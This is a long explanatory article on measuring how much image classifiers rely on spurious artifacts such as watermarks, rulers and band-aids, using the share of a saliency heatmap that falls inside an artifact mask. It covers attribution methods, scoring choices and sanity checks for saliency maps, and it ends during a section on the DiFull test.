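# Measuring shortcut reliance by the share of a heatmap that falls on an artifact

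## What does it mean to measure a shortcut with a heatmap?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its answers on an incidental feature of its training data instead of on what its makers wanted it to recognise. The standard example is a photographer's watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied a model that was good at detecting horses in photographs and found that in some of them it relied mainly on a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. They spotted this in a heatmap, which gives each pixel in the image a number for how much it mattered to the answer. Researchers have since used heatmaps to measure this kind of reliance. They mark the pixels where the watermark sits, add up the importance inside that region, and report it as a share of the total, often before and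 after trying to correct the model.

The horse photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images for comparing recognition programs on twenty kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two programs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the small local patterns in an image as a long list of statistics and applies a linear rule to the list. The other was a deep neural network. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network, so the test results did not reveal a problem. In the heatmaps, the important pixels lay on the horse and rider for the network but mostly on the tag for the Fisher vector program. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say nobody had noticed it in almost a decade.

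The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector program no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector program classified it as a horse. These are example images and not a measured rate, but they are better evidence than the heatmap because only the tag changed, and the Fisher vector program's output changed with it. The researchers used the heatmap to choose what to edit, but a heatmap score alone doesn't test whether the edit changes the output.

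Both programs are classifiers, which take an input and score each class on a list. In a neural network, the raw score for a class is its logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A heatmap usually explains a single logit. An artifact is a feature of the input that should have no bearing on the task, like the tag. A shortcut is a rule that the model learned because the artifact appeared with a label in the training data, such as classifying a picture as a horse because it has the tag. Since the shortcut is part of the model, a picture can contain an artifact that a particular model does not use, as with the neural network and the tag.

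The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a real horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. In this case too, people had to change the input to establish what he was relying on.

Medical images often contain artifacts that correlate with the diagnosis. Rieger, Singh and colleagues reported in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019) that, in a large public collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones. A model that learns to associate band-aids with benign lesions could miss a melanoma that happens to have one beside it. Rulers and skin markings tend to accompany malignant lesions, according to Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues in *Ensuring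 Medical AI Safety* (2025). In chest X-rays, the artifact can be a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues noted in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that these tokens and rates of pneumonia often differ between hospitals.

Inspecting heatmaps one by one can miss shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and still missed a second shortcut, this time in the neural network. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the image borders to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. They found this only after a computer had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises most work of this kind for going image by image, with no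 statistical test across the dataset.

One approach is to compute a single number per image and average it over a test set. Pahde and colleagues use artifact relevance, the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the artifact mask. The mask is the set of pixels that someone has marked as the artifact, so this only works for artifacts that have a location. When Pahde and colleagues brightened the X-rays of one class, they had no region to mark and reported no artifact relevance for that artifact.

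### Where the numbers in a heatmap come from

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one output, and gives every pixel (or token, in a text) a number for its importance to that output. Most of the heatmaps in this literature come from six methods or families of methods, whose definitions of importance differ. Below, f(x) is the logit for an image x.

The simplest heatmap shows the input gradient, which is the rate at which the logit would change if one pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that this describes how the output changes when the image changes slightly and does not explain the output itself. In a linear model, for instance, a pixel's gradient is its weight, however bright the pixel is.

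Integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there" and is often a black image. The method moves in small steps along a straight line from baseline to image, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its value in the image and its value in the baseline. The results add up to f(x) minus the logit for the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets zero, even if the model relies heavily on it.

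Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps, passes the model's output value backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions: R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j, where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Under this basic rule, the pixels' relevance values add up to f(x), though several LRP variants split the relevance differently.

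Grad-CAM works at a later layer, usually the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image. The maps may be as small as 7 by 7 cells, so a small tag can share a cell with whatever is next to it.

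SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Pixels are added one at a time, with background values filling in for those still missing. A pixel's credit is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over every possible order. There are too many orders to try them all, so practical versions approximate the average.

Occlusion covers one patch of the image, often with a grey square, and records how far the logit falls. Repeating this across the image gives the heatmap. Occlusion comes closest to cutting out the watermark, although the grey square adds something new to the image.

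### Presence, decodability and reliance

An artifact's presence, its decodability and the model's reliance on it are easy to confuse. Presence means the artifact is in the input. Decodability means someone could read it from the model's internal activations (the values its neurons take while it processes the image). Reliance means the artifact changes the model's output.

The X-ray study shows why we should separate the presence of a shortcut from a model's use of it. Zech and colleagues trained a network only to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and on 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The well-known heatmaps that highlight the metal token come from this network, not from a pneumonia detector, so they cannot show that a pneumonia detector used the token. The heatmaps do show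 that the X-rays contain plenty of information about where they were taken.

To measure reliance, Zech and colleagues ran a different experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a model on each group. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

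| Pneumonia rate in the group | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, outside hospitals in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from other hospitals. This is strong evidence that the model was using the hospital as a cue, but it isn't evidence about the token in particular. The network trained to identify the hospital could recognize an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from, on average, 35.7 of the image's 49 regions taken individually. A mask around the token would have left out most of those regions.

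An artifact can also be decodable from a network's activations without the network relying on it. The usual test for decodability is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from one layer's activations whether the artifact is in the image. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) trained one skin-cancer network on data in which 40% of the melanoma images had an inserted microscope lens, and another on data without the lens. It then ran both networks on the same test images, some with the lens, and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the lens explained after controlling for the diagnosis and the other artifacts. The lens had an effect in the early layers of both networks because it was in the images. That effect had faded a few layers before the output in the network trained without the lens, but lasted all the way to the logit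 in the network trained with it.

An ordinary linear probe did much worse at telling the two situations apart. On the clean network, it gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance when lens and melanoma were strongly correlated in the test images, even though this network had no chance to learn that correlation. The new method gave the lens less than 1%. Rane and colleagues caution that their method is observational and advise checking its findings with targeted tests.

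Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the artifact and keeps everything else the same. An experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) measures reliance almost exactly this way, without using a heatmap. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions in ink, so the experimenters added four purple dots at random positions to synthetic skin images and recorded the average change in the model's log-probability for "malignant".

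A model can rely on an artifact even when it is missing from the image. Suppose a watermark appears mostly with dogs in the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a model trained on such data may be overconfident in "dog" when the watermark is present and in "cat" when it is absent. In the second case, the heatmap has no watermark to highlight.

Artifact relevance is meant to measure how much a model relies on an artifact. But gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM don't involve removing the artifact and running the model again, so anyone reading the score has to infer what would happen without the artifact from how the model processed the unaltered image.

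### The inference, in both directions

Researchers who use this measure take a high share of the heatmap on the artifact to mean that the model uses the artifact. If the share is low after a correction (any retraining, fine-tuning or editing meant to stop the model from using the artifact), they conclude that it no longer does. Both inferences assume that attribution scores reveal what a model has learned, which Clark and colleagues describe as a common assumption.

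Rieger and colleagues used heatmaps to illustrate both their claim that an ordinary network looks for the band-aids and their claim that their corrected network had stopped doing so. The ordinary network's heatmaps are bright over the band-aids, and the corrected network's are darker there. Their accuracy figures are weaker evidence. On test images without band-aids, the AUC was 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.89 for the corrected one, but such images reveal little about how a model responds to band-aids. To their credit, Rieger and colleagues state that their approach depends on the explanation method being truthful.

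Pahde and colleagues put less weight on the heatmap. Their main evidence that a correction worked is accuracy on a test set where they inserted the artifact into images of every class, so that a model that relies on the shortcut would do badly. They cite the fall in artifact relevance as further support.

A high share is good evidence of reliance only if the attribution method doesn't also highlight artifacts that the model ignores, perhaps because they are bright and have sharp edges. For a low share to be good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the artifact, any remaining reliance would have to show up as attribution inside the mask. An attribution method could meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

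The watermark case offers some support for reading a high share as reliance on the artifact and a low share as the absence of reliance. The Fisher vector model's heatmap was concentrated on the tag, and its answers changed when the tag was removed. The neural network's heatmap was concentrated elsewhere, and its answers did not change. But the network showed no sign of ever having learned the shortcut. A corrected model did learn it and has since been trained or edited to remove it, in some cases by penalising the heatmap itself. I would not assume that a low share means the same thing in both kinds of model.

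## How is the score computed, and which choices change it?

Artifact relevance is a simple fraction. Let R_i be the attribution of pixel i, and let M be the artifact mask. Then:

artifact relevance = (sum of |R_i| over the pixels in M) / (sum of |R_i| over all pixels)

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) apply this definition to LRP heatmaps in *Reactive Model Correction*. The bars stand for absolute value, so evidence against a class adds as much to the sum as equally strong evidence for it. The score runs from 0%, when all the attribution lies outside the mask, to 100%, when all of it lies inside.

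Suppose a ruler covers 4% of a skin photograph and gets 12% of the absolute attribution. Its artifact relevance is 12%, which sounds low. But a heatmap of random noise would put about 4% of its total on the ruler, so the ruler has three times what its size alone would give it. Clark and colleagues build this comparison into their score:

area-normalised score = (mean of |R_i| inside M) / (mean of |R_i| over the whole image)

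This ratio equals artifact relevance divided by the share of the image that the mask covers. For the ruler, it is 12 / 4 = 3.

The raw percentage is hard to interpret without the correction for area. Bareeva and colleagues placed up to ten background objects in computer-rendered pictures of birds, and three uncorrected networks gave those objects between 4.0% and 5.2% of the total relevance. That share could reflect a strong emphasis on the objects if they covered a tiny part of the image, or no emphasis if they covered a larger part.

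The maximum area-normalised score depends on the size of the artifact. The ruler would score 25 if it received all the attribution. The watermark that Clark and colleagues used covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1% of the image, so its score can't go above about 8.3. A score of 2 means the artifact received 24% of the attribution if it is the watermark, but only 8% if it is the ruler.

### Related scores and what they reward

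Other researchers use several similar scores to test whether an attribution method highlights the right object, so for them a high score is good. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten geometric shapes and paired them with about 140,000 questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The rendering software supplies an exact mask of the objects that matter for each question.

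Arras and colleagues define two scores. For a heatmap without negative values, relevance mass accuracy is the attribution inside the mask divided by the total attribution. This is the same fraction as artifact relevance, but for the object instead of the artifact. Relevance rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels by attribution. If the mask has K pixels, it is the fraction of the K highest-attribution pixels that lie in the mask.

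The pointing game is a cruder measure that counts a hit if the heatmap's highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced this with an "energy-based" version, the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the box. *SS-CAM* (2020) writes it as the attribution inside the box divided by the attribution inside plus the attribution outside, which is again the same fraction, with a rectangle as the mask. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an intermediate version that counts every pixel above a threshold as a hit or a miss, so the result depends on the threshold.

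Intersection over union (IoU) also needs a threshold, which turns the heatmap into a set of highlighted pixels. IoU is the number of pixels in both this set and the mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. It reaches 1 only if the highlighted region matches the mask exactly. Arras and colleagues argue that a classifier may need only part of an object, in which case a correct heatmap gets a lower IoU.

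The ruler example shows how far these scores can differ. Suppose the photograph is divided into 100 equal cells with a total attribution of 100, and the ruler fills four of them. In one heatmap, each ruler cell has an attribution of 3. In another, a ruler cell full of tick marks has 9 and the other three have 1 each. In both heatmaps, the remaining 96 cells total 88, with several slightly above 1 but none reaching 2, the threshold for IoU.

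| Score | Attribution even along the ruler | Attribution mostly on the tick marks |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact relevance | 12% | 12% |
| Area-normalised score | 3 | 3 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A model that recognises rulers by their tick marks relies on rulers just as much as one that uses the whole object. So scores that add up attribution make more sense for measuring reliance than scores that increase with how much of the mask the heatmap covers.

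### Which output, and which sign

Researchers have to choose which output to explain before they can add up the attribution. Arras and colleagues explain the logit of the model's predicted answer. Other options are the logit of the correct class or of the class that the artifact accompanied in training.

With Grad-CAM, the choice of which class to explain can determine whether the artifact shows up at all, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Suppose a network has learned to associate band-aids with benign lesions, so a band-aid lowers its melanoma logit. The band-aid then disappears from a heatmap for melanoma, but it may be the brightest region in a heatmap for the benign class. The choice doesn't always matter this much. Arras and colleagues aren't surprised when heatmaps for different classes look alike, because an ordinary image classifier processes the image in much the same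 way for every class until its last layer.

The score can also depend on whether the heatmap explains a single logit or the difference between two. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if a ruler adds 2 to every logit, no probability changes, but a heatmap of any one logit can still attribute a lot to the ruler. To find out whether the ruler affects the choice between melanoma and benign, it is better to explain the difference between those two logits.

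Next comes the sign. Suppose the ruler's 12 units of attribution consist of +6 on the dark tick marks and −6 on the pale plastic, while the rest of the image has +58 and −30. There are three ways to compute the ruler's share:

| Values counted | On the ruler | Whole image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Signed | 0 | 28 | 0% |
| Positive only | 6 | 64 | 9.4% |

In the signed sum, the positive and negative attributions inside the mask cancel, so the ruler's share is zero. If the attributions were accurate, this would mean that the ruler's effects on the logit offset each other, and 12% would overstate its influence. But a signed share can also be undefined. With +8 and −4 on the ruler and +42 and −46 elsewhere, the attributions for the whole image sum to zero, and the share can't be calculated.

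Absolute values avoid this problem, but the score no longer shows whether the artifact pushes the model towards a class or away from it, and it is no longer tied to the size of the output. Under the basic LRP rule, the signed values add up to the logit, so the signed sum inside the mask is the part of the logit that LRP assigns to the artifact. With absolute values, an artifact relevance of 12% does not mean that the ruler supplies 12% of the logit.

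### Colour channels, smoothing and rescaling

A colour image has red, green and blue values for each pixel, and most attribution methods give a number to each. These three numbers have to be merged into one per pixel, and positive and negative attributions can cancel when they are added. If the attributions are +3, −2 and −1, adding them and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values first and then adding gives 6.

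Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten rules, four of which set negative values to zero first. For each attribution method and each score, they reported the rule that gave the best result. That is reasonable in a benchmark where the relevant objects are known, but someone auditing a real model doesn't have that information. Clark and colleagues used one rule for all their methods, taking absolute values and then averaging over the channels.

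Some variants of the gradient methods square the values, which gives the largest values a bigger share of the total. In the even version of the ruler example, each ruler cell has a value of 3 and the other cells average about 0.92. If the other cells all have exactly that average, squaring raises the ruler's share from 12% to 31% and its area-normalised score from 3 to 7.7, even though the model is the same.

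SmoothGrad, one of two forms of smoothing, averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The user must choose the strength of the noise and the number of copies. Arras and colleagues tried five noise levels and between 20 and 300 copies, while the method's inventors recommend a narrower range of noise and 50 copies.

The other form spreads attribution across neighbouring pixels, as Grad-CAM does when it enlarges its coarse map to the size of the image. Some of the attribution for a thin artifact then falls outside the mask. A long ruler loses more this way than a compact sticker of the same area because the ruler has a longer edge.

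Rescaling a heatmap can change the artifact's share. Dividing the whole heatmap by its largest value leaves every share unchanged. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses min-max normalisation, which first subtracts the smallest value from every pixel, before computing the energy-based pointing game. If the lowest cell in the ruler example has 0.5, this subtraction reduces the ruler's total from 12 to 10 and the rest of the image's from 88 to 40, so the ruler's share rises from 12% to 20%. If the lowest value is already zero, the subtraction has no effect.

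With this many choices, scores from different papers are not comparable even when they have the same name. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its heatmaps' energy fell inside the object's box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reports 51.14% for the same method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. That difference is larger than the range across all six methods in the later paper, which scored between 47.76% and 52.43%.

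### Where the mask comes from

The most reliable masks come from experiments in which the researchers added the artifact themselves. Bareeva and colleagues got the exact outline of each object planted in their rendered bird images from the rendering software. Clark and colleagues knew which pixels their watermark changed, but the watermark was translucent, so some pixels inside the mask also showed part of a cat or dog. Attribution to those pixels could be for the animal rather than the watermark.

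For artifacts that were in the data all along, someone has to draw the mask or derive it. A hand-drawn mask is often too loose. Suppose a person draws a box around the ruler that covers 8% of the image instead of 4%, and the extra skin gets the same attribution per cell as the rest of the background. Artifact relevance rises, because the box takes in more of the heatmap, while the area-normalised score falls, because the extra area is unremarkable. If the ruler lies diagonally and needs a much bigger box, the distortion is severe:

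| Mask | Share of image | Artifact relevance | Area-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 4% | 12% | 3.0 |
| Loose box | 8% | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Box around a diagonal ruler | 30% | 35.8% | 1.2 |

The heatmap is the same in all three rows. The diagonal ruler looks like a serious problem on artifact relevance and almost no problem on the area-normalised score. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that outlines would be more accurate than boxes. If a mask is too tight and covers only half of an evenly highlighted ruler, artifact relevance drops to 6%, while the area-normalised score stays at 3.

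Drawing thousands of outlines by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers largely automate it with a network. They collect images with and without the artifact and find a direction in one layer's activations, called a concept activation vector, that separates the two groups. For a new image, they measure how far its activations point in that direction and use LRP to trace this number back to the pixels. The heatmap shows where the network detects the artifact, whether or not the artifact affects the diagnosis. They then apply a threshold to turn the heatmap into a mask.

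Bareeva and colleagues did this for band-aids, skin markings and reflections in skin photographs, using one layer of the VGG16 network. They discarded heatmaps that highlighted unrelated regions and kept pixels with values above 0.3. Pahde and colleagues set the threshold with Otsu's method, which picks it automatically from the distribution of values.

This is partly circular, because LRP helps to draw the mask and also supplies the attribution measured inside it. If LRP misses part of a ruler when the mask is drawn, attribution to that part is counted as attribution to the background. Discarding poor heatmaps by hand makes the masks cleaner, but the score then describes only the images on which the localisation worked.

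### When the mask and the model disagree

Pahde and colleagues tested how well such heatmaps locate artifacts whose true position they knew. One was a black circle, imitating the view through a microscope, which they added to melanoma photographs. The other was a timestamp that they added to images of the digestive tract. They recorded both the share of relevance inside the true mask and the IoU after thresholding, for several layers of two networks. These are the results for an early and a late layer of each:

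| Network and layer | Circle: share in mask | Circle: IoU | Timestamp: share in mask | Timestamp: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 4th convolutional layer | 50% | 0.14 | 18% | 0.26 |
| VGG16, 13th convolutional layer | 32% | 0.08 | 44% | 0.52 |
| ResNet50, 1st block | 55% | 0.16 | 28% | 0.42 |
| ResNet50, 4th block | 40% | 0.04 | 69% | 0.58 |

In the early layers, the circle scores higher than the timestamp on the share of relevance inside the mask but lower on IoU. This is because, as the example heatmaps show, both networks responded to the circle's border rather than the whole masked area, so much of the relevance fell inside the mask but left most of it empty. The circle's IoU never rose above 0.16 in any layer tested.

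This makes sense for a convolutional network, whose early filters respond largely to local contrast. A uniformly black area has contrast only at its edge, but a person marking the artifact would include the whole area. Pahde and colleagues conclude that a heatmap may locate an artifact poorly when the model represents it differently than a person does.

The mismatch also affects the area-normalised score. If a black region fills 40% of an image and gets 50% of the attribution, nearly all of it along the rim, its score is 1.25, which suggests almost no emphasis. If the rim covers 5% of the image and has 45% of the attribution, a mask of the rim alone would score 9. Redrawing the mask to fit the heatmap would let the heatmap influence the region on which it is scored. It is safer to set the mask in advance and report a separate score for the rim.

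The choice of layer also affects the score. In ResNet50, the share of relevance on the timestamp was 28% when Pahde and colleagues used the first block and 74% when they used the third. For the circle, the first block did best. Anyone who derives masks this way has to choose a layer for each artifact, which is hard without true masks to check against.

### Averaging over images

A published score is usually an average over many images, and the method of averaging can change it. Suppose one image has a total attribution of 100, with 50 on the artifact, and another has a total of 1,000, with 100 on the artifact. The average of the two shares is 30%. Dividing the combined artifact attribution by the combined total gives 150 / 1,100, or 13.6%. Averaging the shares treats every image equally, which is normally what people want, since the total attribution often reflects little more than the size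 of the logit.

Averaging area-normalised scores has a different weakness, because a few images with very small artifacts can dominate the result. An artifact that covers 1% of an image can score up to 100, while one that covers a quarter can score at most 4.

Averaging the score across images can also hide heavy reliance on the artifact in a few of them. If 90 images have an artifact relevance of 2% and ten have 92%, the average is 11%, the same as if every image had 11%. But a model that depends heavily on the artifact in a tenth of cases poses a different problem from one that gives it slight weight in every case. To avoid this, Clark and colleagues plot the whole distribution. They also compute the score for the same region on two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without. The copy without the watermark provides a baseline for that image, so they don't have to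 assume that an unmarked region would score exactly 1.

Some images may have no score. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes produced a heatmap that was zero everywhere, which makes the share 0 / 0. The average depends on whether these images are dropped or counted as zero, so a careful report would state how many there were.

### Artifacts that have no location

Every score so far compares a region with the rest of the image. A change in brightness, blur or colour affects the whole image, so its mask would have to include every pixel. Artifact relevance would then be 100% and the area-normalised score would be 1 for every model and heatmap, so neither score could measure how much a model relies on the artifact.

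Clark and colleagues found a partial way around this for brightness. They converted photographs from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation, and trained networks on the results. This gave lightness its own channel, so they could divide the attribution to that channel by the average over all three. A result of 1 means no emphasis on lightness, and the maximum is 3. The method doesn't work for an ordinary network trained on red, green and blue values, because brightening a picture raises all three. It doesn't help with blur either, because blur changes how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and no single channel contains it.

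The score can fail for a colour shortcut even when the colour is confined to one object. In Colored MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, a digit's colour usually goes with its label in training. The model should use the digit's shape instead of this shortcut, but shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a mask around the digit captures both. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, compare attribution on useful, spurious and noise pixels, but caution that attribution methods are unreliable when the useful and spurious features overlap. In those cases, they measure how much more strongly each neuron in the network responds to one class than to the others on test data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

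## Do attribution methods pass basic tests of depending on the model?

Artifact relevance can measure reliance only if the heatmap depends on what the model learned. If an attribution method gives nearly the same heatmap for a trained and an untrained network, the share on a ruler reflects the photograph and not the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of this dependence, and several widely used methods did badly on them.

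### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then does the same to the next layer down, and continues until every layer is random. After each step, they recompute the heatmap and compare it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixels and SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Their largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

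In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them, so the network can only memorise the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. The original experiment overstated the failure because a bug kept these heatmaps identical even after the early layers were random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug, but also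 found that guided backpropagation's heatmap stayed the same when only the last layer was random, even though that layer determines the prediction.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap. The rank correlation between signed values dropped to about zero almost at once, but the correlation between absolute values stayed much higher. This is a problem for artifact relevance, which uses absolute values.

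With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's value by an average gradient, so random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image. Suppose a white sticker with pixel values of 0.9 covers 4% of a photograph, and the remaining pixels have values of 0.3. If the random gradients are about equally large everywhere, the sticker's share is (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.3), or 11%. Dividing that by the sticker's 4% of the area gives an area-normalised score of 2.8, even though the network has learned nothing.

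### Why some heatmaps barely depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a different problem in many variants of LRP, which pass back only positive contributions or give them extra weight. With positive contributions only, each step backwards multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change the heatmap's overall strength but not its pattern, and the overall strength cancels out of artifact relevance.

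A made-up network with two neurons per layer, one covering the artifact and one covering everything else, shows how quickly this can happen. At each step back, the artifact neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the artifact neuron in the layer below and 30% to the non-artifact neuron there. The non-artifact neuron passes 40% of its relevance to the artifact neuron below and 60% to the non-artifact neuron below.

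| Steps back | Artifact's share if all relevance starts on the artifact | Artifact's share if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% |

After four steps, the artifact gets about 57% whether the top of the network put all of its relevance there or none.

Real layers are larger and messier, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the directions of the results. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. They also compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class in the intact network. The affected methods gave almost identical heatmaps, with a structural similarity (SSIM) close to 1, while the other methods had an SSIM between 0.4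 and 0.8.

The basic LRP rule avoids this problem because it keeps negative contributions, which can cancel positive ones. In common ReLU networks, though, it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it can produce the noisy copy of the image instead. Many people combine rules, using the basic one in the last layers and a positive-weighted one in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change this combination's heatmaps, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker. That could still change the artifact's share of the heatmap, so readers need to know which rule was used in each layer to judge a published LRP score.

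*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these methods more sympathetically, as showing what information the model used rather than assigning scores to inputs. If that is right, the heatmaps may still be useful to look at, but there is little justification for summing their values inside a mask.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a heatmap for a trained network should highlight it, and a heatmap for a random network may well do so too. The similarity between the two heatmaps is therefore not evidence against the method.

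They therefore built tasks where the right answer differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both pictures for a random network and for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but only the espresso after fine-tuning on the task.

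A skin photograph with a lesion and a ruler is more like these pairs than like a single digit, so the objection matters here. But it doesn't fully resolve the doubts about guided backpropagation, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, and a method that barely depends on the last layers can still pass if training changed the earlier ones. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

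Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of evidence. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly on tests that randomize the model's weights. But they clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the regions each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell.

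One explanation is that gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy. SSIM depends on the covariance between two heatmaps, and two unrelated noisy heatmaps have almost none, so a method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score.

Another is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to a lake surface, no set of random weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of inputs to a neuron is at least K times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group rarely contributes more under random weights. For K = 5, the probability that it does is at most about 6%. And in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave the output largely unchanged,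 in which case a faithful heatmap should also stay largely the same.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but reject it for ranking methods. That seems right. But their objection doesn't refute the finding by Sixt and colleagues about two classes, because that comparison used a trained network with its weights intact.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages the heatmaps of about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises from the bottom layer up. With the noise averaged out, the gradient methods did worse, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on the smaller ResNet-18. Their "efficient" version sorts the attribution values into a histogram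 and computes its entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy once every layer is random.

The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the 2018 result. All ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all passed the yes-or-no check, but none did well in absolute terms. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions. The efficient version is also limited for measuring shortcuts because a histogram doesn't record positions. If all the attribution moved from the lesion to an equally large ruler, the entropy would not change.

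### Disconnecting part of the image

When a test randomizes a model's weights, it is unclear how much the heatmap should change. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid this problem with a test called DiFull, in which some pixels cannot affect the output. They arrange four images in a two-by-two grid, pass each separately through the convolutional layers and give each its own classification head. The score for the top-left image can depend only on that image, so any attribution elsewhere is an error. They put another image of the same class in the bottom right to see whether a method wrongly attributes the score to it.

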